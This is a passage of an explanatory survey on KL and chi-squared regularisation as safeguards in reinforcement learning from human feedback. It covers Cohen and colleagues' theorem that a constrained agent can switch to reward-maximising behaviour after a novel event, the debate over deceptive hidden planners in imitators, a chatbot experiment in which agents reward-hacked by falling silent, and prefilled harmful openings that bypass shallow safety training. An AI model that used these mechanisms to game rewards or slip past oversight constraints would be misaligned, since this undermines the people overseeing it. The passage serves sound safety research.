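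Huang and colleagues combine the chi-squared penalty with a KL penalty. The KL term keeps every probability above zero and lets them train directly on preferences. They prove that with n comparisons and a well-chosen coefficient, the trained policy's true reward falls short of any other policy's by at most an amount proportional to √(C/n), where C is 1 plus that other policy's chi-squared divergence from the reference. The agent does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well, even if the data cover other policies poorly.

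The theorem assumes that people's choices follow a standard model in which they choose the better reply more often as the difference in reward grows. It also assumes that rewards lie between 0 and some R, that the policies training can produce include the best one for the combined penalty, and that the rewards implied by those policies are bounded. The bound contains a factor of e²ᴿ, about 22,000 for R = 5, so it is more useful for showing how the shortfall shrinks with data than for estimating its size.

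The main example from Huang and colleagues has a safe reply with reward 0.5 and two other replies, each so rare that about 13% of the time neither appears in the data. One rare reply is worth 1 and the other 0, and the learner may guess wrongly which is which. If it does, an agent trained on 10,000 comparisons with a KL penalty chooses the worthless reply about half the time at λ ≈ 0.054, and more often at smaller λ. With the chi-squared penalty, the agent can keep its loss to around 1/√n. Doubling the KL penalty's λ from 0.054 would also work well in this example, but they construct a more elaborate one in which no KL coefficient works.

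### Regularising the states the agent visits

Another repair changes what the agent has to stay close to. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) point out that an agent can choose nearly the same actions as the reference in every situation and still end up in very different situations. In their simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy reward overweights the cost of insulin. If the agent gives slightly less insulin than the reference each time, its actions stay close to the reference's, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

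They therefore compare occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure is the share of time it spends in each state-action pair, with later steps discounted. Small differences in how two policies choose actions can produce a large difference between their occupancy measures. At a discount factor of 0.99, an average divergence of 0.01 nats per action can become as much as 1 nat between occupancy measures.

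Laidlaw and colleagues call a proxy r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward, over the states and actions that the reference policy visits, is r > 0. They count it as reward hacking when an agent trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the reference. Their main theorem covers any agent that visits only states and actions the reference also visits. With rewards measured in standard deviations under the reference, it says

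true improvement ≥ (1/r) · ( proxy improvement − √( (1 − r²) · χ² ) ),

where χ² is the divergence between the two occupancy measures. Take a correlation of 0.8 and a proxy improvement of one standard deviation. If χ² is 2, the true reward must have risen by at least 0.19 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the bound is −0.25 and guarantees no improvement. The theorem does not promise that an agent with a positive bound exists, but it lets designers recognise one when they have it. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same definition.

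Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea in five environments. The table shows each method's median true reward over five runs, using its best coefficient.

| Environment | Reference policy | No regularisation | KL on actions | χ² on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
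| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |

Every form of regularisation prevented the collapse that occurred without it. Regularising occupancy helped most in glucose control, where the KL penalty on actions gave no improvement over the reference policy. In the pandemic simulation, the best variant, at −10.24, recovered only about a fifth of the possible gain.

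For a chatbot that writes a single reply, the two kinds of closeness coincide, so that row compares only chi-squared with KL. The difference of 0.13 is smaller than the standard deviation of the KL runs, 0.27. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the distinction between actions and states to matter more for language models that hold long conversations or use tools. Kwa and colleagues note that their result also applies to a KL penalty on occupancy, so changing from actions to states is not enough to deal with heavy-tailed errors.

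Occupancy measures are hard to calculate, so the method trains a second network to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the reference policy's and estimates the divergence from its output. The researchers also chose each coefficient by looking at the true reward, which is harder to do outside a simulation. The theorem suggests a coefficient that depends on r, but estimating r requires measuring the true reward on a sample of the reference policy's behaviour. If that sample contains no disasters, the estimate of r can be close to 1 even though the proxy gives a disaster the highest reward.

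## When the reference policy is only a learned imitation

The limits on rare and impossible outcomes hold if designers can keep the agent's policy π close to the trusted policy τ. Developers of language models instead train an imitator β on a record of people's actions and keep π close to β. Imitation training makes KL(τ‖β) small, and the penalty or budget makes KL(π‖β) small. Safety depends on KL(π‖τ), which can be large even when the other two divergences are small.

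### No triangle inequality

Two policies can each be close to a third in KL divergence and still be far from each other, because KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality. Cohen and colleagues state in Proposition 1 that, however small ε is, KL(π‖β) and KL(τ‖β) can both be at most ε while KL(π‖τ) is infinite.

The proof needs only two outcomes. Suppose the clerk never pays a refund at once, while the imitator and the agent both do so with probability p, where p is half of ε (or one half, if ε is above 1). Then

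KL(π‖β) = 0,

KL(τ‖β) = ln( 1/(1−p) ) ≤ ε,

KL(π‖τ) = ∞.

The agent in this proof is identical to the imitator, and an occasional early refund may do little harm. The infinite divergence removes the guarantee for impossible outcomes, but a weaker one remains. If the clerk never produces some outcome, the data-processing inequality limits its probability under the imitator to 1 − e^(−ε), or roughly ε, where ε is now KL(τ‖β) for the whole episode. The outcome can therefore be treated only as rare, and the limits for rare outcomes are weak. Even if ε were a millionth of a nat, an agent with a budget of 10 nats could raise the outcome's probability to 76%.

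Designers also have no good way to confirm that ε is so small. The training loss equals ε plus the entropy of people's choices, and nobody knows that entropy exactly. Designers also measure the loss only on recorded situations, which may not include the one where the agent misbehaves.

### What a Bayesian imitator leaves open

One might hope that a better imitator would solve the problem. Cohen and colleagues therefore study an idealised one, a Bayesian mixture, written ξ. It starts with a list of candidate models of the trusted policy. Each model ν has a prior weight w(ν), and the weights sum to one. After a history h, each model's weight becomes proportional to its prior weight times the probability it gave to that history. The mixture then predicts the next action a by averaging:

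ξ(a|h) = Σ_ν w(ν|h) · ν(a|h).

Suppose the list contains two models of the clerks, with prior weights of 99.9% and 0.1%. In the first, the clerks forward every refund request to a manager. In the second, they do the same until the first request in Portuguese arrives, and from then on they pay every refund immediately. A million forwarded requests in English leave the weights unchanged, because both models predicted every one of those actions.

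When the first Portuguese request arrives, the mixture gives immediate payment a probability of 0.1%. An agent that pays at once incurs a KL divergence of ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. The first model ruled out immediate payment, so the second now has all the weight, and the mixture predicts immediate payment with certainty from then on. The total KL divergence stays at 6.9 nats however many more refunds the agent pays.

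The second payment adds no KL penalty because the mixture predicts from the whole history, which begins with the clerks' actions and continues with the agent's. It does not distinguish between the two, so it treats the agent's first payment as evidence of how the clerks behave. A language model used as a reference policy does something similar, since it predicts each token from text that the agent has partly written.

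The example is a case of a general inequality. A sum of non-negative terms is at least as large as any one of them, so for every model ν and every sequence of future actions, ξ gives that sequence at least w(ν|h) times the probability that ν gives it. Taking logarithms and averaging,

KL(ν‖ξ) ≤ ln( 1 / w(ν|h) ),

over any number of steps.

This inequality makes the mixture a good learner. Suppose the trusted policy is on the list with a prior weight of 2^(−1,000,000). The mixture's total divergence KL(τ‖ξ) is then at most about 693,000 nats, or an average of 0.0007 nats per action over a billion actions. But the inequality also applies to every other policy on the list. An agent can follow any of them for any length of time, and the bound on the total KL divergence depends only on that policy's weight when the agent starts following it.

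### Solomonoff induction

The weight that a harmful policy keeps depends on the list and the prior. Cohen and colleagues use those of Solomonoff induction, a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s. Its list contains every model that a computer program can express, and a program of length ℓ bits has prior weight 2^(−ℓ). No program is the beginning of another, which lets the weights sum to one. Each additional bit halves the weight, which makes Occam's razor precise. A model that needs 20 more bits than another starts with about a millionth of its weight.

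The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces or computes it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, while a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits. The exact figures depend on the programming language, but changing the language shifts them all by at most a constant.

No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly, because some programs run forever and no general test can identify them. Cohen and colleagues prove that some approximations approach it as computation increases. They chose Solomonoff induction as a model of extremely careful and open-minded reasoning because they think a failure there should worry anyone building increasingly careful and open-minded systems.

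### Optimising after an unprecedented event

Theorem 1 concerns the first time an event happens. An event E is a set of histories, such as all those that end with a request in Portuguese. E is unprecedented if no earlier part of the agent's history belongs to it. The proxy reward is a utility function U that scores each complete history between 0 and 1.

Suppose E happens for the first time after history h. Choose any target v below the highest expected utility the agent could achieve from there, as predicted by ξ. Then there is a policy π whose expected utility is above v and whose divergence satisfies

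KL(π‖ξ) ≤ Δ · ln 2 nats, where Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v·ξ(h)) + d.

Here ξ(h) is the probability the mixture assigned to the history so far, and d is a constant that does not depend on U, E or the length of the agent's life. The proof builds the policy in five steps.

1. Write a program that searches for a policy with an expected utility above v and then follows it. The program needs a description of U and the number v·ξ(h), which tells it when to stop searching.
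2. Take any program s on the mixture's list and write a variant s′. As long as E has not happened, s′ runs s. Once E has happened, it runs the search program's policy. The variant is at most Δ bits longer than s.
3. Because of the extra length, the prior weight of s′ is at least 2^(−Δ) times that of s.
4. Until E happens, s and s′ make identical predictions, so no amount of data changes the ratio of their weights.
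5. The weights of the original programs sum to one, so the variants together have a weight of at least 2^(−Δ). After E, every variant predicts the actions of the same policy π. The mixture therefore gives each sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that π gives it.

The log-ratio of π to ξ is then at most Δ·ln 2 for every sequence of actions, so its average is too. The theorem in the 2024 version divides Δ by log 2 instead of multiplying. With natural logarithms, the stated bound is still true but about 2.1 times as large as the one the proof establishes. With base-2 logarithms and the divergence in bits, the two bounds agree.

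If Δ is 20 bits, the variants have at least about a millionth of the weight, and the agent can pursue the proxy reward without restraint with a total KL divergence of at most 13.9 nats. This bound does not depend on the number of actions, so over a long run the average divergence per action is close to zero.

The theorem shows that such a policy exists. An agent that finds the best policy within a budget of 13.9 nats must do at least as well as π, so its expected utility is also above v. The bound does not depend on the trusted policy, so it is the same whether or not the clerks would ever take the actions in question.

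Limiting the reward protects against heavy-tailed errors but does not help here, because U in this theorem already lies between 0 and 1. Limiting the largest probability ratio also fails if the limit allows a factor of 2^Δ. Limiting chi-squared divergence works better. Suppose Δ = 20 and an agent follows π some of the time and the rest of the mixture otherwise. It could follow π about 76% of the time within a KL limit of 10 nats, but only about 0.5% of the time within a chi-squared limit of 24.

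### Waiting for something new

Copying the reference policy uses none of the KL budget, so an agent with no urgent task can simply wait until E happens.

The event need not be important or related to the reward. In Cohen and colleagues' proof of Proposition 2, it is the arrival of a particular time step, such as the ten-billionth, and there is always some unprecedented event of this kind still to come.

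More training data does not remove such events. The number of trusted actions does not appear in the theorem's bound, and a longer record helps only because more of the simplest events have already occurred, so K(E) is larger for those that remain. By Proposition 2, which Cohen and colleagues take from a 1970 theorem by Zvonkin and Levin, the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity. To see why, suppose that a steadily rising computable function f, such as log log t, has passed n but not yet n+1. The moment when f passes n+1 is still to come, and describing it requires only the program for f, whose length is fixed, and the number n+1, which takes roughly log₂ n bits. For large n this total is far less than n, so an event with complexity far below f(t) bits has yet to occur.

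Increasing the data from a thousand steps to 10²⁴ steps raises the cap by only two or three nats. This is because the next power of ten is 10⁴ in the first case and 10²⁵ in the second, and writing the exponent 25 takes only a few more bits than writing 4.

However, the proposition does not limit how long the agent must wait. An agent that begins after 10²⁴ steps would have to wait nine times as long as the entire history to reach 10²⁵. More realistically, the clerks' record might contain 10¹² actions and the agent might take a million. A history of 10¹² steps contains about a million periods of that length, so most of them contain no step number that can be described in much less than 20 bits. A record a thousand times longer adds about 10 bits, or 7 nats, to that description length. For events defined by the clock alone, more data therefore makes a finite agent somewhat safer, but only logarithmically.

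Other events may be simpler and come sooner. Cohen and colleagues point to self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets. For a language model, a conversation dated after its training data ends is an unprecedented event with a short description, and is certain to occur if people keep using the model.

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) leave the reference policy unchanged and try to make the agent itself avoid unfamiliar strategies. Their agent considers it possible for a reward to be as low as some large negative number −L, although the true rewards all lie between 0 and 1. After a long run of high rewards, it becomes averse to novel schemes because it believes they could lower its reward much more than they could raise it.

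### How large the cap is

For the theorem to matter, Δ must be small enough for a realistic budget. Its four terms are very different in size.

K(E) can be a few dozen bits or less if a simple new event occurs. The constant d covers the code for a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few conditional statements. Cohen and colleagues call it small but give no figure. In a compact programming language it might be hundreds of bits, or a few thousand.

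The term K(v·ξ(h)) is harder to interpret. The search program can approximate expected utilities only from below, and only before they are divided by ξ(h). It does this by running more and more programs for longer and longer, and it stops when the running total for some policy passes v·ξ(h). Cohen and colleagues observe that v can be adjusted to make this product a simple number, though this may lower the target.

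We can estimate the size of this term. Let u be the product for the best achievable v. Some power of two, 2^(−n), lies between u/2 and u, so specifying n is enough to set a target of at least half the optimum. Seven more bits of precision bring the target within 1%. Here n is roughly the number of bits of information in the history. If that is a billion, specifying n takes about 30 bits, plus several to mark where the number ends. The term is then about 45 bits in total, or 31 nats, and a history a thousand times longer adds about 10 bits. So this term can grow with the training data, though only logarithmically, whereas Cohen and colleagues write that only K(E) changes.

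K(U) depends on where the reward comes from. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that observes its rewards and has a utility function that adds them up, which takes only a very short program. In language-model training, the reward usually comes from a separate network whose scores are not part of the text. The smallest reward model in Gao and colleagues' experiments had 3 million parameters. If describing it took even one bit per parameter, the cap would be about 2 million nats, which is too large for the theorem to be useful in practice.

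The same proof also works without a search program. For any policy π that a program can compute, the variants can switch to π after E, and the divergence is at most K(π) + K(E) bits plus a constant. A complicated reward model may well give a high score to a very simple behaviour, which an agent can then adopt with little KL divergence. In Cohen and colleagues' language-model experiment, the simple behaviour was silence. They acknowledge that being optimal is not what makes silence simple, so the experiment does not support the claim that optimising policies are simple in general.

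The table shows what an agent could do for various values of Δ. The last two columns apply the calculation for rare outcomes to an agent that follows the optimising policy only some of the time.

| Δ, bits | Minimum weight of the variants | KL that suffices to optimise every time | Chance of optimising with 1 nat | Chance of optimising with 10 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 in a million | 13.9 nats | 9.5% | 76% |
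| 50 | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 34.7 nats | 3.3% | 31% |
| 100 | 1 in 10³⁰ | 69.3 nats | 1.6% | 15% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10³⁰¹ | 693 nats | 0.15% | 1.5% |

These chances are minimums, since the mixture may give the optimising policy more weight than the proof requires. A budget below the cap therefore offers limited protection. With Δ = 1,000, an agent with a lifetime budget of 10 nats can still run the optimising policy in about one life in 65. Keeping that chance to one in a million requires a budget below about 0.0007 nats. A lifetime budget of 693 nats is realistic, since modest improvements to 10,000 customer complaints used 1,200 nats.

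Language-model training usually gives the agent a new KL budget for each conversation, and the reference policy is conditioned only on that conversation. The agent therefore has to incur the KL divergence of the switch in every conversation, and the event that makes the switch plausible has to appear there too. The theorem assumes one uninterrupted episode, which is more favourable to the agent in this respect.

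### Whether a near-maximal reward is dangerous

The theorem shows that the agent can get close to the maximum proxy reward. To draw a conclusion about safety from this, we must also assume that policies this close to the maximum are unacceptably risky.

Cohen and colleagues describe a setting in which the premise is plausible. The agent acts in the real world, no safe strategy permanently earns nearly as much as taking control of its own reward, and the agent is clever enough to notice. They add that any behaviour that makes near-maximal long-term reward almost certain must involve extensive control over threats to the agent, including threats from people. They also cite Turner and colleagues, who found that optimal policies tend to seek power, defined as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals.

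The premise is much weaker for an agent with a short, narrow task, because the agent's opportunities matter more here than the formula for its reward. If an agent writes one reply and a reward model scores it, the highest-scoring reply may be gibberish but cannot take control of anything.

The precision required also depends on the gap between safe and unsafe strategies. Suppose the best safe strategy earns 0.98 and the best unsafe one 0.99. A policy guaranteed to exceed 0.97 could be safe or unsafe. Ruling out the safe strategies requires a guarantee of more than 0.98, so the target must lie within about 1% of the optimum, which takes the seven extra bits in the estimate above. If safe strategies come within a millionth of the optimum, the target needs about 20 bits of precision, or 14 nats. This increase is modest, so the premise fails only where safe behaviour earns almost exactly as much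 as unsafe behaviour.

Both v and the agent's expectations come from the mixture ξ, which predicts observations as well as actions. An unsafe strategy raises the expected utility only if ξ predicts that it will work. Solomonoff induction, with unlimited computation, would probably learn whether it will work from enough data, but a real agent might not.

### Whether neural networks behave like the mixture

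The authors describe their reliance on Solomonoff induction as the main limitation of their negative results. To support using it, they cite lectures by Ilya Sutskever, who argues that neural networks generalise well because they approximate a preference for short programs. Some features of real language models also fit the argument. The usual output layer gives every token a probability above zero, so no action is impossible under the reference policy, and imitation training barely penalises assigning a small probability to something people never do.

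But a network does not store a weighted list of programs. The proof relies on Bayes' rule to preserve the variants, because the rule never lowers the weight of a model relative to another that made the same predictions. Training a network has no such guarantee. Two networks that agree on all the training data have the same loss, so which one training produces depends on the architecture and the training algorithm. In a new situation, a network might be far more confident than the mixture that people will carry on as before, or it might be less confident. Designers cannot count on either, because the training data do not determine which will happen.

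Solomonoff induction also ignores running time. A short program that searches all possible policies has a high prior weight, even if it would take longer than the age of the universe to choose one action. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so it cannot run that search.

The argument is weaker when the agent plans much better than the reference, because the reference cannot predict the agent's next move and the agent incurs more KL divergence at every step instead of once. The mixture in the theorem follows the optimising policy perfectly after the switch because it contains that policy, but a real reference can follow only behaviour it can predict. Repetition and silence are the easiest to predict, and elaborate plans are presumably the hardest. As reference models improve, they should be able to predict more elaborate plans, so the KL penalty should become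 a weaker safeguard against those plans.

Designers could avoid the theorem by leaving the variants off the imitator's list. But people do behave differently in new circumstances, sometimes abruptly, and an imitator that rules this out will sometimes give a very low probability to what the trusted policy does. Cohen and colleagues conclude that designers who need a reference policy should not aim for ideal Bayesian imitation. They propose a more cautious imitator that asks for help when its models disagree.

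### Is pure imitation safe?

Cohen and Hutter (2025), two of the researchers behind the theorem, argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an advanced program trained to imitate people would very likely not cause human extinction. They reject the idea, which the theorem may seem to imply, that imitators are dangerous in themselves.

Their main argument is that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. An imitator that took control and then allowed extinction would therefore be an extremely poor imitation in both respects. Training pushes the imitator towards being indistinguishable from people, which is a safe target, so anyone who predicts disaster should have to justify every step of their prediction.

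Critics object that nobody has ever had the ability to take total control, so there is little historical evidence about who would try. Some people want far more wealth and power than they have, and an imitator with new abilities might use them as such a person would. Defenders reply that most people eventually lose interest in further gains, that people usually acquire power gradually, and that even a tyrant would rarely want everyone dead. The objection is stronger against the claim that imitators would never seize power than against the claim that they would not cause extinction. It also applies to a perfect copy of the trusted policy, because the designers trust that policy based on how people behave with the abilities they have now.

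Most of Cohen and Hutter's paper answers six arguments that an imitator would turn against people. Three of these, including two from Eliezer Yudkowsky, involve a part of the program that pursues its own goals. Yudkowsky's first argument is that a good predictor has to decide where to direct its attention, and the part that makes these decisions would take over the world to predict better. They reply that this part has only ever affected a computation, so the simplest model of its effects ends when the computation does and gives it no reason to think it can influence the outside world. Yudkowsky's second argument is that an imitator of people who make plans must itself be able to plan. Cohen and Hutter agree, but point out that computing a plan inside a simulation does not carry it out.

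The third such argument applies Evan Hubinger and colleagues' idea of deceptive alignment to imitation. It supposes that a hidden planner imitates people faithfully during training so that training leaves it intact, then pursues its own goals once developers deploy the program. Cohen and Hutter reply first that training selects the planner only for its contribution to accurate predictions, so it has no need to model a world that lasts beyond the next update. Their second reply is that the planner's only useful job during training is to approve the output of the part that imitates people, which a constant could do equally well, so further updates should put the planner's parameters to better use. They admit that this second reply is not conclusive, partly because it depends on the network's architecture.

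Critics have a further reason to expect hidden planners. A human brain takes a great many bits to describe, and a program that reasons about the world and works out what people would do might be shorter. A preference for short programs would then favour it over direct imitation. Neither side has much evidence from existing systems about whether such a program would ever stop imitating.

Gwern Branwen argues that if an imitator treats its past outputs as the beginning of a story about a superintelligent machine, it may continue the story to its end. Cohen and Hutter answer that human authors can write that a character takes over the world, but they don't know how to do it themselves, so the imitated text would contain no working plan.

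Paul Christiano argues that, in Solomonoff-style prediction specifically, some of the programs that reproduce the data may contain simulated beings who deliberately output human behaviour and wait for a good moment to insert a harmful mistake. To reproduce the data, these beings must choose our world from some range of important and exploitable worlds. Cohen and Hutter reply that a program that sampled directly from that range, without the beings, would be simpler and explain the data just as well. Christiano considered his argument only possibly correct for the systems people will actually build.

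The remaining argument, from David Krueger, is the closest to Theorem 1. "Achieve X" is often a simpler idea than "achieve X as a human would". An imitator might therefore model some human actions as optimal ways to achieve X, and later pursue X by optimal means, such as taking control of all available resources. Cohen and Hutter object that no person has ever behaved optimally in that sense, so the data contradict this hypothesis. One could save it by supposing that people act optimally only in a few special contexts, but Cohen and Hutter call this a "curiously cumbersome" model of the data.

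A defender of Krueger's argument can answer that a neural network may learn to plan in general before it learns the limits and habits of human planners, and that it would be dangerous in between. Cohen and Hutter consider a related worry, that a messy system might settle on an explanation that is close to the right one but wrong. They expect an advanced learner to make the small correction that fits the data better. This is convincing for mistakes that show up in the data, but it does not cover behaviour in situations the data do not include.

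### Safe to sample, unsafe as a reference

The proof of Theorem 1 relies on the same kind of cumbersome model that Cohen and Hutter dismiss. Each variant predicts that people will act like people until E and optimally afterwards. The two papers are consistent because they use the imitator differently.

Sampling a lifetime of actions from a Bayesian mixture is the same as drawing one model at random, with probability equal to its current weight, and following it throughout. Suppose the variants that optimise after E together have a weight of one in a million, and the other models behave safely. A program that only samples from the mixture then has a one-in-a-million chance of optimising after E. If developers tested the imitator by sampling 10,000 lifetimes, they would have about a 1% chance of seeing the behaviour. By this standard the imitator is quite safe, and Cohen and Hutter need only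 show in their replies that harmful models are implausible.

A reinforcement learning agent looks for whichever behaviour earns the most reward within its KL budget, rather than drawing a model at random. If the imitator gives a model a weight of one in a million, the agent can follow that model with a KL divergence of about 14 nats. Showing that a harmful model is implausible therefore establishes a minimum KL divergence for following it, and the designers still have to compare that minimum with the budget. Similarly, image classifiers can be highly accurate on ordinary photographs and still fail on images that someone has altered slightly to fool them.

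An agent with a KL budget of zero is a pure imitator, so the arguments for the safety of imitation apply to it. As the budget grows, the agent can give more probability to behaviour that the imitator almost never shows. Cohen and Hutter recommend that regulators treat imitators differently from agents that plan over the long term, but a KL-regularised agent does not count as an imitator merely because it started as one.

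Cohen and colleagues offer the same mechanism as a partial explanation of the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues measured. A text can be fairly close to what the imitator would write but much further from what a person would write, and a reward model that learned from ordinary text may badly misjudge it. This explanation still depends on the reward model being faulty. Gao and colleagues' own explanation, based on unfamiliar text, implies that true quality would fall even if the reference policy were the trusted policy itself. Gao and colleagues' experiments do not separate the two causes, because every reference policy they used was a learned imitation.

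## Experiments with language models

To test whether their argument about learned imitations matters in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained a language model to play a teacher in a written chat. The teacher earns reward when a simulated student replies in a positive tone. A KL budget keeps the teacher close to an ordinary text predictor, whose training data presumably contains very few conversations in which a teacher refuses to speak.

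### The silent teacher

Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight model from Mistral AI, generates the student's lines and is also the reference policy for the agent, which plays the teacher. Cohen and colleagues used the base version, which was trained only to predict text. Each time the student finishes a reply, a small classifier rates the reply's sentiment between 0 and 1, and the agent receives this rating as its reward. The episode ends after 256 tokens.

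A cheerful student is a plausible sign of a good teacher, at least while the teacher talks as people do. But an empty reply counts as neutral and earns 0.5, so an agent that maximises the sum of its rewards can gain by fitting many empty exchanges into an episode. For example, if an ordinary exchange takes 40 tokens and earns 0.9, while an empty one takes 8 tokens, an episode has room for six ordinary exchanges, with a total reward of 5.4, or 32 empty ones, with a total of 16.

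The agent chooses tokens using a single trainable layer on top of Mixtral. The layer takes as input the activations of Mixtral's last three hidden layers and the fraction of the episode that remains, and outputs one number for each of the 32,000 possible tokens. The program adds these numbers to Mixtral's scores to get a proposed distribution. If the layer's outputs are all zero, the proposed distribution is Mixtral's prediction.

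Another output sets the share of the remaining KL budget to use on the next token, and the program blends the proposal with Mixtral's prediction so that the divergence matches this target. With 20 nats left and a share of 1/16, for example, the target is 1.25 nats. Training also penalises proposals that diverge by less than the target, so that later proposals leave more room to control the divergence through blending.

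Cohen and colleagues trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10, for 6 million steps each. They raised the budget from zero to its final value over the first half of training. They discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it earned much less reward than the others.

The 20-nat agents learned to say nothing. They used much of the budget on the first few replies, after which Mixtral predicted more silence from both speakers, so continuing required almost no further divergence. They also switched from double to single spacing between lines, which made room for more exchanges and again used budget roughly only once. The 10-nat agents did not have enough budget to change the spacing and could not guarantee silence, but they still used nearly all their budget trying to produce it, with moderate success.

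The researchers then trained the agents for another 3 million steps on episodes of 512 tokens, with the same total budgets. Although this halved the average divergence per token, the teacher gave empty replies about as often as before at 10 nats and more often at 20. A budget of 20 nats over 512 tokens has the same average as 10 nats over 256, about 0.04 nats per token, but it led to more empty replies.

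GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts and rated the base model's teaching "better" than the 20-nat agent's by 88.7% to 11.3%, and better than the 10-nat agent's by 84.7% to 15.3%. It chose the 10-nat agent over the 20-nat agent by 82.3% to 17.7%. It also rated the base model as a more complex or unpredictable teacher than the 20-nat agent 96% of the time.

### How far the result goes

The published margins of error, about 4 percentage points for the "better" ratings, imply roughly 300 comparisons per pair of agents. They account for chance variation in which transcripts the judge saw, but not for differences between training runs, and only three runs remained at each budget. Discarding the weak run is defensible because the theory concerns agents that optimise well, but one of the four 10-nat agents did not optimise well. GPT-3.5-turbo is a weak judge by current standards, but this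 matters little for the 20-nat agents because it is obvious from the transcripts that the teacher has stopped talking.

The architecture may explain some of the early divergence. At the start of training, each token's share is 1/16 of the remaining budget, a rate that would use up half the budget in 11 tokens. The agent can learn to save its budget, but it initially tends to use it early. The more important finding, that continuing the silence adds little KL divergence, does not depend on this design.

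The experiment tests only part of the theory. Unlike the agent in Theorem 1, the silent teachers needed no unprecedented event, and silence is a simple behaviour whether or not it is optimal. If the best exploit had been an elaborate conversation, a case the experiment did not test, 10 or 20 nats might not have been enough. The paper describes both Mixtral and the training process as too weak to validate the theory directly.

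There seems to be no published replication of the Mixtral experiment, with Mixtral or a newer model. A newer model could change the result in either direction. A better predictor might assign a higher probability to teachers answering their students, which would increase the KL penalty for the first silence. It might also predict continued silence sooner, which would reduce the penalty for later silences.

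### What 10 nats imply about people

An agent with a budget of 10 nats could always do something that Mixtral does once in 22,026 episodes, since e¹⁰ ≈ 22,026. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who, like the 10-nat agents, repeatedly says nothing to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you". They infer that these agents are more than 10 nats from the source of Mixtral's training data, although they are within 10 nats of Mixtral.

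This follows if the agent is silent in every episode. If it is silent in only some, the calculation for rare outcomes requires the behaviour to be much rarer among people before the divergence must exceed 10 nats:

| Share of the agent's episodes with the behaviour | Frequency among people must be below |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 22,000 |
| 90% | 1 in 96,000 |
| 80% | 1 in 500,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 1.9 billion |

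The inference depends on the share of episodes that contain the behaviour, not the share of replies. An agent that leaves half its replies empty might still be silent several times in nearly every episode, and the inference would then need only a frequency near the top of the table. A looser description of the behaviour, however, will also match human text more often. The 20-nat agents are silent more reliably, but showing that they are more than 20 nats from people would require the behaviour to have a frequency below one in 485 million in human text.

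Nobody knows these frequencies. Mixtral's training data also presumably include blank scripts and worksheets, in which speakers' names alternate with no text between them. A predictor that continues such a page correctly will seem to be predicting that teachers stay silent. The agents are plausibly further from real teachers than from Mixtral, but the figure of 22,026 does not establish this.

### A few tokens decide the reply

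The silent teachers changed a few early tokens and otherwise followed the reference policy. Other training methods produce a similar pattern, even without a budget that encourages it. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba, compared a 32-billion-parameter base model with versions trained by reinforcement learning to solve mathematical problems. It measured their differences using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is related to KL but is symmetric and never exceeds ln 2. In a version trained without a KL penalty, over 83% of token positions showed almost no divergence from the base model. In a version trained with a more restrictive method, over 98% did. On average, the changes were largest at the start of a reply, with a smaller rise near the end.

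When the team replaced a small fraction of the base model's tokens with the trained model's choices during generation, the output gradually recovered the trained model's accuracy. Replacing a similarly small number of the trained model's tokens with the base model's choices removed the gains. A low average divergence per token is therefore normal for a model whose behaviour has changed substantially. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy example answers, spread the divergence much more widely across tokens.

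*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports KL(safety-trained model‖base model) at each token of harmful answers to 330 harmful requests. For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the divergence was far higher at the first few tokens than later. Safety training had mostly taught the models to begin with a refusal. Even a model with no safety training usually continues a refusal once it has begun. The Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers made it start with "I apologize, but I cannot".

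*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) explains why training stops there. After the opening words of a refusal, the base model already predicts the rest confidently, so the later tokens provide almost no training signal. The model never has to learn to recover from a harmful beginning.

Such a model is a poor reference for a KL constraint. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat produced a harmful reply 42.1% of the time. If a given request has that probability of a harmful continuation, an agent could make the continuation certain with a further ln(1/0.421) ≈ 0.87 nats of KL divergence. Nearly all the protection comes from the reference being unlikely to begin a harmful answer. If it would do so one time in 10,000, producing the whole reply with certainty requires about 10 nats, of which the opening accounts for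 9.2.

Qi and colleagues also trained the model on artificial examples that begin with a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal. This raised the divergence at later tokens and reduced the rate of harmful replies after five supplied tokens to 2.8%. By the same calculation, the harmful continuation would need about 3.6 nats instead of 0.87. Newer methods can spread the divergence differently. In *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, the divergence stayed high throughout replies to safety prompts and low on general ones. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the divergence between the safety-trained model and its unaligned counterpart rose while the model assessed a request, peaked near the token that records its decision, and then fell.

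### Staying close to a safe model during fine-tuning

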